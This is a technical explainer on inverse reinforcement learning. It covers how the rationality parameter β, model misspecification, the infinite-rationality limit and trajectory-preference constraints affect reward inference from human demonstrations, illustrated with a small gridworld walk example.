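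*Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2025) covers the case where several people demonstrate the same task. Its method, IRLEED, gives each person a β and a personal bias that is added to the shared reward, and fits the βs, the biases and the shared reward by gradient ascent. It raises a person's β if their demonstrations earn more reward, including their bias, than the model predicts, and lowers it if they earn less. People with a higher β have more influence on the shared reward. Only the ratios between people's βs are meaningful, because the scale of the rewards is not fixed.

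In gridworlds with five simulated demonstrators, IRLEED's policies earned 30 per cent more on average than those of maximum-entropy IRL, which treats all demonstrations alike. The advantage was largest when demonstrators were consistent but had biased rewards, a problem that separate βs alone would not solve. On the Atari game Space Invaders, adding recordings of human players to those of a simulated expert raised IRLEED's score from 768 to 910, while IQ-Learn's stayed at about 755. However, the gridworld demonstrators followed IRLEED's own model, and only the gridworld experiments checked the inferred rewards. Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that the true reward is not the only one that maximises their likelihood. The method could set the shared reward to zero and explain each person's behaviour entirely by their bias, so they add a penalty on large biases.

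A person may also be more careful in some states than in others. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) makes β a function of the state, so that it multiplies the reward at each state along a trajectory. With one demonstrator, a high β in a state looks the same as a large reward there, so Lerner concludes that the method needs several people who share a reward. Lerner tested the method only on a toy grid, where it recovered the parameters that had generated the data. Lerner also planned tests on recordings of 88 people playing a cooking game but did not run them.

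The problem is smaller when β multiplies Q-values and the reward has few weights. On the walk, how often a person takes each path at B determines the ratio between the weights. Their choices at S then show whether they are more careful there than at B.

A separate β for each feature can represent a demonstrator who attends to some features more than others. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a person teaching a robot to carry a coffee cup past a laptop. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, so the cup's distance from the laptop varies. In the paper's model, each feature's β multiplies its reward weight, so the robot cannot tell from the demonstrations whether the person does not care about the laptop or was not attending to it.

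Merker and colleagues look for features that vary more across the demonstrations than they do when a simulated demonstrator optimises them. The robot then names such a feature and asks for new demonstrations that account for it. The learner gives that feature a high β in the new demonstrations and a low β in the original ones. In simulations with up to five extra demonstrations, this generally recovered the reward better than asking about randomly chosen features.

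They also tested the request on 12 people guiding a real robot arm. Naming the neglected feature improved the learned reward slightly, by 0.021 on a normalised scale. Asking for more demonstrations without guidance lowered it by 0.018, and first showing people the robot's current behaviour lowered it by 0.016. But without the separate βs, demonstrations given after the robot named the feature also lowered it, by 0.017. When the researchers applied the separate βs to all three conditions, the differences were no longer statistically significant. Most of the measured benefit therefore came from knowing which feature to weight more heavily. The robot always named the correct feature, so the study did not test how well the robot can identify that feature with real people.

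### Errors that no β can describe

All these versions of β describe variation around the best choice, but people also make systematic errors. Suppose a walker with the rival weights and β = 1 wrongly believes that the direct path has three mud cells instead of one. The walker values Direct at −5 and Round at −4, and so takes Round 73 per cent of the time. On the true map Direct is better, and no positive β gives Round a probability above one half. A learner that knew the walker's weights and calibrated β on the walker's choices would estimate β at about 0.2, even though the walker is no noisier than before. A learner that kept β = 1 and inferred the weights from the choices at S would conclude that a mud cell is as bad as three extra steps.

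Chan and colleagues simulated eight kinds of irrationality by changing parts of the Bellman equation. A myopic demonstrator, for example, plans only a few steps ahead, and an optimistic one overestimates the chance of good outcomes. In 20 random problems with 64 candidate rewards each, treating these demonstrators as softmax-rational with β = 10 often left the learner worse off than if it had ignored the demonstrations. Knowing the kind of bias but not its strength was often enough to do much better.

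Ghosal and colleagues' results suggest that part of this damage came from fixing β at a high value. In their simulations, fitting β helped with myopia and with a tendency to judge an experience by its most intense moment. For simulated people with both biases, regret was 0.37 with β = 1, 0.11 with a fitted β, and 0.05 with a correct model of the biases, on a scale where a random policy scores 1. Fitting β did not help with optimism, where the best-fitting value varied from one reward to another and so did not carry over from calibration. A low β can limit the harm from a bias by making the learner give the data less weight, but it doesn't correct the bias.

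Chan and colleagues also found that a bias can make demonstrations more informative if the learner models it correctly. In a simulated driving task, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four possible rewards. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead sometimes went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. The three-step drivers' behaviour provided about one of the two bits needed to identify the reward, while the seven-step drivers' behaviour provided almost none.

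Theoretical results differ on how accurate the model has to be. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that the softmax model is robust to many kinds of misspecification, whereas a model of perfectly optimal behaviour is robust to none. But no standard model is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) extends that last result to arbitrarily small errors and to almost any sensible model of behaviour.

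A small error in a demonstrator's beliefs can mislead the learner. Suppose two people believe that an action is equally likely to lead to either of two outcomes, but the real chances are 51 and 49 per cent. One person values the outcomes at +1,000 and −1,000, and the other values both at 0. Both expect 0 on average, so they behave identically. At the real odds, the action is worth 20 to the first person and 0 to the second. The learner can't distinguish them by their behaviour, so it must be wrong about at least one of them.

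Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more optimistic conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They also prove that when actions are continuous, an arbitrarily small error in the model can produce a very large error in the reward, but the model error in that proof falls exactly on the recorded actions, which is unlikely in practice. For their positive result, they assume that the data identify a single reward, which rules out cases like the two people above, and that the log-likelihood is strongly concave, with c measuring how sharply it curves. Under these assumptions, they prove that the expected squared error in the reward parameters is at most 2/c times the average KL divergence between the person's real and modelled choices.

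On the walk, the softmax over Q* violates the second assumption because its log-likelihood is not concave in the weight on mud. The bound can also be very loose, since for false beliefs about transitions it contains the factor 1/(1−γ)², which is 10,000 at γ = 0.99.

Hong and colleagues' experiments are more persuasive. They simulated people with false beliefs, myopia or incomplete training, in gridworlds and a spacecraft-landing game, and found that small errors in the learner's model of the person led to small errors in the inferred reward. They also trained a policy to imitate 10 people who played the landing game and tended to misjudge gravity and crash. As they moved the learner's model from near-optimal play towards this policy, the inferred landing position became steadily more accurate. The learner had only one unknown number to infer in each experiment, so the results provide little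 evidence about problems where many rewards fit the behaviour. A restrictive set of features or a prior against extreme values can reduce the ambiguity that the negative results depend on, but the practitioner has to justify those restrictions on other grounds.

The usual model of discounting may be wrong. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, describe a person who divides a reward t steps away by 1 + t. Joining a gym has a reward of −1, exercising one step later has a reward of −16, and the benefit one step after that is 30. Before joining, the person values the whole plan at −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so they join. After joining, they value exercising at −16 + 15 = −1, so they go home. A softmax model with ordinary discounting has to treat one of these choices as a mistake or conclude that the person likes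 paying for membership. Skalse and Abate prove that even unlimited data from such people generally can't determine which policy would be best under ordinary discounting.

### Signs that the model is wrong

If the scale of the reward is fixed, a fitted β close to zero is a warning, because even the best softmax model predicts the choices barely better than chance. The person may be choosing almost at random, the reward may lack a feature, the list of actions may be wrong, or the person may have false beliefs, like the misinformed walker whose fitted β was 0.2.

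The practitioner should also compare value gaps state by state. Under the rival weights and β = 1, the model predicts an average gap of 0.27 at S, but the misinformed walker's average is 0.73. At B, where the walker's beliefs are correct, the gaps match the prediction. Ordinary noise would produce roughly the predicted gap in every state, so an excess in only one state suggests a bias or a missing feature there.

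Another check is to infer the reward separately from different parts of the data, such as different states, days or people. With the weight on steps fixed at −1 and β = 1, the misinformed walker's choices at S imply that a mud cell is as bad as three steps, while the choices at B imply that it is as bad as one step. Posteriors can also disagree because too high a β makes each one overconfident, so it is worth repeating the comparison with a lower β.

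These checks can miss a bias if the resulting behaviour resembles softmax choice under a different reward. In Ghosal and colleagues' simulations of extreme myopia, a softmax model fitted the behaviour closely, but many rewards fitted about equally well, and the learner did worse than one with the correct model. If the checks locate a problem in one state, the learner can drop that state's factors from the likelihood and keep the rest. If it drops the misinformed walker's choices at S, the choices at B give the correct penalty for mud.

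## Letting rationality go to infinity

A practitioner who believes that the demonstrator almost never errs can let β go to infinity instead of choosing a value for it. The reward has to stay fixed as β grows, because behaviour depends only on their product. In the limit, the likelihood reduces to a set of inequalities between Q-values, and the scale of the reward stops mattering. If the recorded actions are best under the weights w, they are also best under 2w or w/10.

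### From probabilities to inequalities

As before, dividing the softmax through by its largest exponential, exp(βV*(s)), leaves only the value gaps Δ:

π(a|s,w) = exp(−βΔ(s,a)) / Σ exp(−βΔ(s,b)), with the sum running over all actions b available in s.

In the denominator, an action with a positive gap contributes an exponential that shrinks to zero as β grows, while an action with no gap contributes 1 at every β. The denominator therefore tends to the number of optimal actions. Each optimal action's probability tends to 1 divided by that number, and each suboptimal action's probability tends to 0.

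Ho and colleagues describe the limit as choosing the optimal action with probability 1, which is correct only when no actions tie for best. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, proves the general result and adds that a worse action's probability can rise before it falls. Under the weights (−1,−10), for example, the probability of Loop at B rises from 33 per cent at β = 0 to 37 per cent near β = 0.15, because Loop gains some of the probability that Cut quickly loses. It then drops to 12 per cent by β = 1.

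The likelihood of a demonstration is a product, so one factor of zero makes the whole product zero. The limit is positive only if

Q*(sₜ,aₜ) ≥ Q*(sₜ,b) for every visited state sₜ and every action b available there.

The rewards that satisfy all these inequalities form the feasible reward set. On the walk, with the weight on steps fixed at −1, this set consists of the rewards with a mud penalty of at least 2. Four sets of weights show the possible outcomes.

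| Weights | Round at S | Continue at B | Limiting likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| True (−1,−5) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0,−1) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| All-zero | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Rival (−1,−1) | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |

Soft Q-values lead to the same inequalities, because they approach Q* as β grows, but they divide probability differently among tied actions. A soft Q-value exceeds Q* by roughly 1/β times the logarithm of the number of best continuations. The softmax multiplies this excess by β, which cancels the 1/β, so the probability of each tied action is proportional to its number of best continuations. Under the all-zero reward, Round still has probability 3/4 and the demonstration has likelihood 1/4.

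As β grows, the whole-trajectory model also approaches perfectly rational behaviour when outcomes are certain. But if outcomes depend on chance and the model multiplies in their probabilities, the modelled person ends up picking whichever action has the best *possible* outcome, however unlikely.

### What happens to the posterior

In the limit, the posterior is the prior restricted to the feasible set, with each remaining reward weighted by its tie factors. If the four sets of weights in the table have equal prior probability, their posterior probabilities are 60 per cent for the true weights, 30 per cent for (0,−1), 10 per cent for the all-zero reward and zero for the rival weights.

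If the prior is a continuous density over weights, exact ties usually have probability zero and the tie factors drop out. Suppose the learner fixes the step weight at −1 and considers every mud penalty between 0 and 10 equally likely. In the limit of infinite β, the demonstration rules out penalties below 2 and leaves those between 2 and 10 equally likely. At β = 5 the posterior is similar but rises gradually around 2, since a penalty of 1.5 still has a likelihood of 0.07.

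The even split between tied actions comes from the softmax formula, not from perfect rationality. Helzner notes that expected utility theory permits any of the tied options without saying how to pick among them. If the walker breaks ties at random, each identical trip multiplies the likelihood of the all-zero reward by 1/6, so after three trips it is 1/216. If the walker breaks ties by habit, the second and third trips don't lower the likelihood any further. Methods that keep only the inequalities assume nothing about ties, so the all-zero reward remains consistent with any number of identical trips.

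Discarding the probabilities does solve the problem of actions listed twice. If a map lists Direct twice, the inequality Q*(S,Round) ≥ Q*(S,Direct) appears twice, and the feasible set stays the same.

### The total value gap

The limit assigns zero to every infeasible reward, whether it misses by a little or a lot. Dividing the log-likelihood by β before taking the limit preserves the difference. Each recorded choice contributes −βΔ(s,a) minus the correction for near-ties, and the correction is never more than the logarithm of the number of actions. After division by β, the correction vanishes and the gap remains:

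log L(w) / β → −Σ Δ(sₜ,aₜ), with the sum running over the steps t.

| β | True (−1,−5) | Rival (−1,−1) | All-zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.19 | −2.07 | −1.79 |
| 5 | −0.00 | −1.14 | −0.36 |
| 50 | −0.00 | −1.01 | −0.04 |
| Limit | 0 | −1 | 0 |

As β goes to infinity, the log-likelihood divided by β tends to −1 under the rival weights, because Round has a gap of 1 and Continue has none. It tends to 0 under the all-zero reward, as it does under the true weights, because dividing by β removes the information about ties.

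The scaled limit is useful when no candidate reward is feasible. Every likelihood is then zero in the limit, and Bayes' theorem would divide zero by zero, so the posterior is undefined for a perfectly rational demonstrator. If the learner instead treats the demonstrator as nearly perfect, by computing the posterior at finite β and then letting β grow, the probability concentrates on the candidates with the smallest total value gap.

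### How large β must be

Since the denominator of the rewritten softmax is at least 1, a suboptimal action with gap Δ has a probability of at most exp(−βΔ). Let Δ now stand for the smallest positive gap in any state, and A for the number of actions. The chance of any mistake at one step is at most (A−1)exp(−βΔ), and over T steps it is at most T times that. All T steps are therefore optimal with probability at least 1−δ if

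β ≥ ln(T(A−1)/δ) / Δ.

With Δ = 0.1, T = 50, A = 4 and δ = 0.01, β must be at least ln(15,000)/0.1, or about 96. Multiplying the number of steps, T, by a hundred raises this only to 142, but halving the smallest gap, Δ, doubles the required β. On the walk, the smallest gap under the true weights is 2, so a β of 3 is enough for 99 per cent confidence. The bound is cautious, and a β of about 2.4 would be enough.

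No single β is large enough for every reward. For a walker with a mud penalty of 2.01, Round is better than Direct by only 0.01. At β = 5, this walker takes Direct 49 per cent of the time, and the bound requires a β of about 600. But treating Direct as optimal would cause only a small error, moving the inferred mud penalty from 2.01 to 2.

The same argument bounds the size of the mistakes when β is known. With probability at least 1−δ, none of the T recorded choices has a gap above ln(T(A−1)/δ)/β. For the two choices on the walk, this bound is 0.88 when β = 5 and δ = 0.05. A learner who allows each choice to fall short by up to 0.88 can still conclude that the mud penalty is at least 1.12. At β = 1 the allowance is 4.4, and every mud penalty of zero or more satisfies the inequalities. The softmax likelihood at that β still favours the true weights over the rival ones by 6.6 to 1, so the inequalities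 discard most of the evidence when the demonstrator is noisy.

A flawless recording is weak evidence that β is large. A walker with the true weights and β = 1 makes a flawless trip 83 per cent of the time, so one such trip cannot justify letting β go to infinity. The best-fitting β is nevertheless infinite if the person makes no mistakes. Helzner compares this to complete separation in logistic regression, where a predictor separates the outcomes perfectly and its estimated coefficient grows without limit.

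### Ng and Russell started from the inequalities

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* begins by using these inequalities to characterise every reward for which a given policy is optimal, with no model of noise. Ramachandran and Amir introduced the softmax likelihood seven years later.

Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, restate Ng and Russell's condition for a reward that depends only on the state. Let r be the list of state rewards, P* the matrix of transition probabilities under the demonstrated actions, and Pₐ the matrix for some other action a. The demonstrated policy is optimal exactly when

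(P* − Pₐ)(I − γP*)⁻¹ r ≥ 0 for every other action a and in every state.

The product (I − γP*)⁻¹ r is the value of each state under the demonstrated policy. Multiplying it by P* or Pₐ gives the expected value of the next state after the demonstrated action or action a. The condition therefore compares following the demonstrated policy with taking another action once and then returning to it. Checking these single changes is enough because a policy that no single change can improve is optimal.

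The condition from the softmax limit uses Q*, which generally isn't linear in the reward. Ng and Russell's condition uses the values of the demonstrated policy, which are linear in the reward, so linear programming can find rewards that satisfy it. The two conditions agree when the learner knows the person's action in every state, because the demonstrated policy's values are then the optimal ones. They can differ when the learner knows the person's actions in only some states. If the learner saw only the choice of Round at S, the softmax limit would require some route through B to be at least as good as Direct, without specifying which.

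Many rewards satisfy Ng and Russell's condition, including the all-zero reward, so they added a preference for rewards that separate the observed policy from the alternatives as much as possible. Zhu and colleagues tested this approach on a 16 × 16 grid with the full optimal policy as input. The inferred reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one, where 1 means proportional and a random reward would score about 0. The optimal policy computed from the inferred reward matched the demonstrated policy in 94 per cent of states. Their condition guarantees that the demonstrated policy is also optimal under the inferred reward, so the other 6 per cent must be states where optimal actions tie, apart from any rounding error.

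Jeon and colleagues take the same limit in their general framework. When β goes to infinity, learning from any kind of choice means finding a reward under which the chosen option is worth at least as much as every other option in the choice set. So a demonstration must be at least as good as every other trajectory. Larian and colleagues use this form for demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops.

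The grounding still matters in the limit. In the earlier example, "stay dry" meant an even mixture of the two dry routes, worth −5 with a step weight of −1. If the person says "stay dry" instead of "take the short way", the mud penalty must be at least 3, whereas the demonstrated walk requires only 2. The instruction requires a larger penalty because, under the model, someone told to stay dry might go round by Loop. A person with a mud penalty of 2.5 would walk by Round and Continue but, under the same model, ask for the short way. If that person said "stay dry" instead, a softmax with a moderate β would treat it as mild evidence against 2.5, but in the limit the poor grounding would exclude the true reward.

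### What one mistake does

Suppose the learner records ten choices at S, nine of Round and one of Direct. At finite β, the most likely difference in value between the two actions is the one that makes Round nine times as probable as Direct, which is (ln 9)/β. At β = 1 this is about 2.2, which corresponds to a mud penalty of 4.2, close to the true penalty of 5.

In the limit, the nine choices of Round require Round to be at least as good as Direct, and the one choice of Direct requires the reverse. The two must therefore be equal, so the mud penalty must be exactly 2. One choice of Round and nine of Direct would give the same result, because the inequalities don't depend on how often the person chose each route. Equality also fits the frequencies poorly. Someone indifferent who chose at random would take Round exactly nine times in ten only about 1 per cent of the time. Someone with the true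 weights and β = 1 takes Direct at least once in ten trips 38 per cent of the time.

Concluding that two actions are equally good is correct when they are, but it can still lead a learner to underestimate its uncertainty about the reward. Brown and Niekum describe a teaching algorithm that measured this uncertainty by the volume of the feasible set of rewards. Two tied actions in one state reduce that volume to zero, so the algorithm stopped even though infinitely many rewards could remain in the set.

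We saw that a trip by Loop and a trip by Direct, added to the usual route, leave only the all-zero reward. A single trip by Round and then Cut does the same on its own. It crosses the same mud as Direct but takes one more step, so only someone who doesn't mind walking could choose it. That person would take Continue to avoid the mud, unless they didn't mind mud either.

These accidents are common at β = 1. For a walker with the true weights, the probabilities are as follows.

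| Number of trips | No mistakes, so the true weights remain feasible | Only the all-zero reward remains |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15% | 37% |
| 20 | 2% | 68% |
| 30 | 0.3% | 84% |

More data therefore makes the learner worse. At β = 5, by contrast, thirty trips have a 99.9 per cent chance of containing no mistakes, so the inequalities work well.

### Allowing for violations

Jeon and colleagues note that early IRL methods combined the constraints with penalties for violating them. A standard way to do this is to add slack variables, which measure how far each inequality is from holding, and minimise their total. With the plain inequalities, the slack for each choice is its value gap, so minimising the total is the same as maximising the scaled limit of the log-likelihood. The drawback is that the all-zero reward always attains the minimum, because it needs no slack.

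Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, gives a version of Ng and Russell's problem that avoids this. The demonstrated action must beat each alternative by a margin of 1, minus a slack variable for that state and action. If we apply this rule to each of the ten choices at S and ignore any penalty on large weights, the total slack is smallest when Round is better than Direct by exactly 1. The total is then 2, all from the single choice of Direct, compared with 10 if the two actions were equal. The inferred mud penalty is therefore 3.

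The margin keeps a few mistakes from overturning the majority choice, but it also makes the reward difference between the two actions the same however large the majority is. Six choices of Round to four of Direct would give the same difference as ninety-nine to one, whereas a softmax would give (ln 1.5)/β and (ln 99)/β. Slack is therefore a reasonable repair for learning which action is better, but a poor one for learning how much better it is.

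Another option is to keep the softmax with a large finite β. No reward then has a likelihood of exactly zero, so good trips can outweigh bad ones. For example, the weights (0,−5) make Loop as good as Continue. For the true weights to stay ahead of these, the learner needs fourteen clean trips to make up for each trip by Loop at β = 5, and twenty-eight at β = 10. As β goes to infinity, no number is enough. A walker whose real β is 1 makes only about seven clean trips for every trip by Loop. The walker's occasional trips through the mud offset some of the shortfall, because they are even less likely under (0,−5) than under the true weights. On average they offset just enough of it if the learner assumes β = 5, but if it assumes β = 10 they don't, and the learner becomes more confident of the wrong weights as the data accumulate. Bajgar and colleagues tested QVIRL with demonstrators at four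 levels of rationality, from random to optimal, and gave the learner each of the four values of β in turn. They also found that the effect of a wrong β depends on how many demonstrations the learner has, so a large β that seemed harmless in a pilot with few recordings needs checking again when more arrive.

### Removing the bad data

If mistakes are rare but large, the learner can try to drop them. The evidence comes mostly from behaviour cloning, which copies the demonstrator's actions without inferring a reward. *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations* (2022) reports a robust version that nearly matched expert performance on simulated robots when up to 20 per cent of 60,000 recorded samples were corrupted. Ordinary behaviour cloning failed badly, and more data did not help. *Robust Maximum Entropy Behavior Cloning* (2021) instead learns a weight for each demonstration,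 giving less weight to those that make the behaviour look more random. The practitioner has to specify the minimum number of demonstrations to trust.

Both approaches rely on good behaviour being more common or more consistent than bad behaviour. A commuter with a bad habit is very consistent, so such a filter would keep the habit and discard the exceptions. Dropping whole demonstrations is also wasteful when they are long. If a person slips at 2 per cent of steps, 64 per cent of fifty-step recordings contain at least one slip. Dropping individual choices is better, and the inequalities allow this because each inequality concerns a single state.

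Sometimes the recorded choices conflict because the demonstrator's goal changed. Zhu and colleagues consider an animal that pursues one subgoal after another in an experiment. No single useful reward makes the whole recording optimal, and solving the original problem is likely to return a reward of zero. They split the recording where the goal changes, infer a separate reward for each part, and require optimality only among the states visited in that part. In their example, a simulated snake chases a target that jumps to a new place each time the snake reaches it. They gave the algorithm the times of the jumps, which a real experimenter would usually have to estimate.

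The learned reward can be zero even when the data don't conflict. Zhu and colleagues' objective includes a penalty on large rewards, weighted by λ, and they prove that when λ is above a certain value, the best solution is zero whatever the demonstrations. A practitioner who gets zero should lower λ before concluding that the data conflict.

### Feasible sets without an optimal demonstrator

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) keeps the inequalities but drops the assumption that any demonstrator is optimal. Instead, the practitioner specifies a limit ε for each demonstrator on how far their expected return can fall below the best possible. A reward is feasible if, under that reward, every demonstrator stays within their limit. With only one demonstrator and ε set to zero, this reduces to the original problem.

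This rule uses the frequencies again. Consider the nine-to-one record with the step weight fixed at −1, assuming that each choice of Round led to Continue. If the mud penalty m is above 2, the one trip by Direct was a mistake and the average loss is 0.1 × (m − 2). If m is below 2, the other nine trips were mistakes and the average loss is 0.9 × (2 − m). With ε = 0.3, m must lie between 1.67 and 5, a range that just includes the true value. With ε = 0.2, the upper end falls to 4, which excludes the true value.

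Kim and colleagues prove two results about how closely the joint feasible set matches the one that an optimal demonstrator would give. The first guarantees a close match if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and has a small ε. The second doesn't need a near-optimal demonstrator, but the demonstrators must be varied enough that every badly wrong reward violates at least one demonstrator's limit. In the walk, for example, someone who always takes Round and Loop loses 2 per trip under the true weights. A learner who knows that the loss is at most 2 can infer that the mud penalty is at least 2, the same bound that the optimal walk gives. If someone else always takes Direct and is known to lose at most 3, the penalty can be at most 5. Together, these two people narrow the penalty further than a perfect walker could, although neither ever takes the best route.

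The method depends on the declared limits. Kim and colleagues assume that the limits exclude none of the rewards the learner is trying to recover, but a practitioner rarely knows a person's loss under an unknown reward. Past scores on a similar task or an expert's rating might supply a limit. A practitioner could also convert a β estimated from calibration data into an average loss, but would then be relying on the softmax model again.

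Likelihood methods tend to assign high rewards to whatever people do often, including their common mistakes, a weakness that these limits avoid. Kim and colleagues constructed datasets for which their own bound on the error is arbitrarily small, while maximum-entropy IRL still has a fixed error even with a separate β for each demonstrator, set from the declared limits. The construction shows that this failure can happen, but not how often it does with real demonstrators.

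Declared limits do not remove uninformative rewards either, because a reward that is the same for every state and action puts every demonstrator within their limit. To avoid this, *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2024) generates some trajectories from a deliberately poor policy, then chooses the feasible reward under which the expert outperforms that policy by the most. In its experiments, a few poor trajectories were enough to avoid an uninformative reward.

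## From optimal actions to preferences between trajectories

The inequalities in the last section compare actions using Q*, so checking a new w requires planning again. Larian and colleagues compare trajectories instead, which needs no Q-values because the demonstration only has to be at least as good as "any alternative trajectory". With a linear reward, each such preference is the inequality w·(Φ − Φ′) ≥ 0, where Φ and Φ′ are the feature counts of the demonstrated and alternative trajectories. The step from actions to trajectories is valid only under certain conditions, which can be seen in the proof.

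### Adding up the value gaps

Take a deterministic problem and a recording that runs to the end. Each action leads to one known next state, so Q*(sₜ,aₜ) is r(sₜ,aₜ) + γV*(sₜ₊₁), and the value gap of a recorded action is

Δ(sₜ,aₜ) = V*(sₜ) − r(sₜ,aₜ) − γV*(sₜ₊₁).

Now multiply the gap at step t by γᵗ and add up the steps. The intermediate values cancel, as they did in the proof for soft Q-values, and the final state has value 0. What remains is

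Σ γᵗΔ(sₜ,aₜ) = V*(s₀) − R(τ),

where R(τ) is the trajectory's return. No gap is ever negative, so the sum is zero only if every gap is zero. And V*(s₀) is the highest return available from s₀, which in a deterministic problem some trajectory actually achieves. The recorded actions are therefore all optimal exactly when no trajectory from the same start has a higher return.

Under the rival weights, for example, V*(S) is −3 and the demonstrated route returns −4. The difference of 1 equals the gap of 1 at S plus the gap of 0 at B.

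The identity also shows that, without discounting, the total value gap from the last section is the amount by which the return of the best alternative exceeds that of the demonstration. With discounting, the trajectory form gives a late mistake less weight than the action form does, but both forms allow the same reward functions.

### The three preferences on the walk

The weight on steps is w₁ and the weight on mud is w₂. The demonstrated route, Round-Continue, has counts (4,0), and the person could have taken three other routes from S.

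| Alternative | Counts | Difference | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | (2,1) | (2,−1) | 2w₁ − w₂ ≥ 0 |
| Round-Cut | (3,1) | (1,−1) | w₁ − w₂ ≥ 0 |
| Round-Loop | (6,0) | (−2,0) | −2w₁ ≥ 0 |

With w₁ fixed at −1, the first row requires a mud penalty of at least 2, the second requires at least 1, and the third always holds. This gives the same feasible set as before without computing any Q-values.

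The preferences are equivalent to the demonstration only as β goes to infinity. At finite β, a learner might score each row as a separate softmax choice between two routes and multiply the results. At β = 1 this gives 0.824 under the true weights and 0.118 under the rival weights, a ratio of 7.0, whereas the whole-trajectory model gave 4.0. The product overstates the evidence because it counts the person's single choice among four routes as three independent choices between two. Listing the same alternative again would inflate the evidence further. The sampling methods described below all use separate comparisons or classifications, so the strength of their conclusions depends partly on how many alternatives they draw.

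### Alternatives must share the start

The proof compares the demonstration only with trajectories from s₀, so "any alternative trajectory" is too broad. Someone who starts at B and takes Continue has counts (3,0), and preferring the demonstrated (4,0) to that would require w₁ ≥ 0. Together with the third row of the table, this leaves only w₁ = 0, and the learner would conclude that the person does not care about distance, when the person had only started further away. Larian and colleagues add the restriction later in the paper, where they define the rewards that demonstrations allow by comparing each demonstration with trajectories from the same initial state.

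If the person chose where to start, trajectories from the other possible starts belong among the alternatives too.

### Chance breaks the link with realised outcomes

Suppose a safe option gives a reward of 1 and a gamble gives 4 or 0 with equal probability. A perfectly rational person takes the gamble because its average reward is 2, but half the time they get 0. If a learner then requires the demonstrated trajectory to be at least as good as the safe one, it imposes the constraint 0 ≥ 1, which rules out the true reward function and every other one.

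A win also misleads the learner, though less badly. Let the prize have an unknown value p. Choosing the gamble shows that p/2 ≥ 1, so p is at least 2, but comparing the realised win with the safe option shows only that p is at least 1.

The proof fails here because Q* uses the average value of the next state, while the trajectory contains the state that actually came up. V*(s₀) − R(τ) therefore equals the total discounted gap plus a term for bad luck. For the losing gamble, V*(s₀) is 2, the return is 0, the gap is 0 and the bad-luck term is 2.

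Comparing expected feature counts fixes the problem, as averaging over outcomes did for the coin toss in Jeon and colleagues' framework. The learner requires w·μ ≥ w·μ′, where μ is the expected counts of the person's policy from the start and μ′ those of any other policy. In the example, the gamble has an expected count of half a prize, which gives the correct condition p/2 ≥ 1. Larian and colleagues use expected counts to define the behavioural equivalence class, the set of rewards that make a given policy optimal. Their experiments have deterministic transitions, so the problem does not arise there.

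The repair requires the learner to know the transition probabilities and what the person would have done after outcomes that did not occur, neither of which a recording contains. With a large number of recordings from the same starting state, the learner can use average realised counts instead of expected ones. After only ten gambles, there is still a 5 per cent chance that the average payoff is below 1, in which case the constraint again excludes the true reward function.

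### Recordings that stop early

A recording can start late, because we take its first state as s₀. For example, if we had seen only Continue at B, the alternatives would be Cut and Loop, and the preferences would be the last two rows of the table.

A recording that stops early is harder to use. If we see only Round at S, the sum of gaps has a leftover term, V*(B), and the condition from the last section, that some route through B must match Direct, becomes

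w₁ + max(3w₁, 2w₁ + w₂, 5w₁) ≥ 2w₁ + w₂.

Because of the maximum, the weights need to satisfy only one of three inequalities: 2w₁ ≥ w₂ if the person was going to take Continue, w₁ ≥ 0 if Cut, or 4w₁ ≥ w₂ if Loop. The feasible set is therefore a union of half-planes, which need not be convex, so the midpoint of two feasible rewards may not be feasible.

The weights (−1,−2.5) are feasible, since Round-Continue returns −4 and Direct returns −4.5. The weights (0.1,1) are also feasible. They describe someone who enjoys both walking and mud and would take Cut after Round, for a return of 1.3 against 1.2 for Direct. At the midpoint of the two, (−0.45,−0.75), Direct returns −1.65 and the best route through B returns −1.8, so someone with these weights would never have taken Round. A learner that averages feasible rewards or uses a linear solver can therefore end up with a reward that contradicts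 the recording.

The learner can solve one problem for each way the recording might have continued and keep all the solutions, but the number of continuations grows quickly, and ten missing choices among three actions already allow 59,049. Prior knowledge sometimes makes this enumeration unnecessary. If we know that each step lowers the reward, so that w₁ is negative, the three inequalities on the walk reduce to 2w₁ ≥ w₂, and the set is convex again.

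Without discounting, a weaker comparison is also always valid. If every recorded action was optimal, the recorded piece must be at least as good as any other path from its first state to its last. This yields no preferences on the walk, since only one path leads from S to B, but it may yield many for a satellite-navigation trace that cuts out halfway across a city.

### Too many alternatives to list

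Four routes can be listed in a table, but a recording of fifty steps with four actions at each step has about 10³⁰ alternatives, which is too many to list. The learner can instead search for the best alternative under a candidate reward, which again takes planning, or it can sample alternatives.

If some alternatives are left out, the remaining constraints are still correct, but the feasible set is too large. For example, a learner that omits Direct concludes only that the mud penalty is at least 1, while the full list of alternatives implies that it is at least 2. A sampled alternative is more informative when it is nearly as good as the demonstration. A random trajectory is often so bad that almost any sensible reward ranks it lower, so comparing it with the demonstration rules out few of those rewards.

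Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, give an optimistic estimate of how many comparisons a learner needs. If each comparison removes about half of the remaining wrong rewards, k comparisons leave about 1/2ᵏ of the wrong rewards, so seven are enough to remove 99 per cent. The estimate assumes that comparisons are drawn at random from all the correct ones, which they acknowledge is infeasible in practice.

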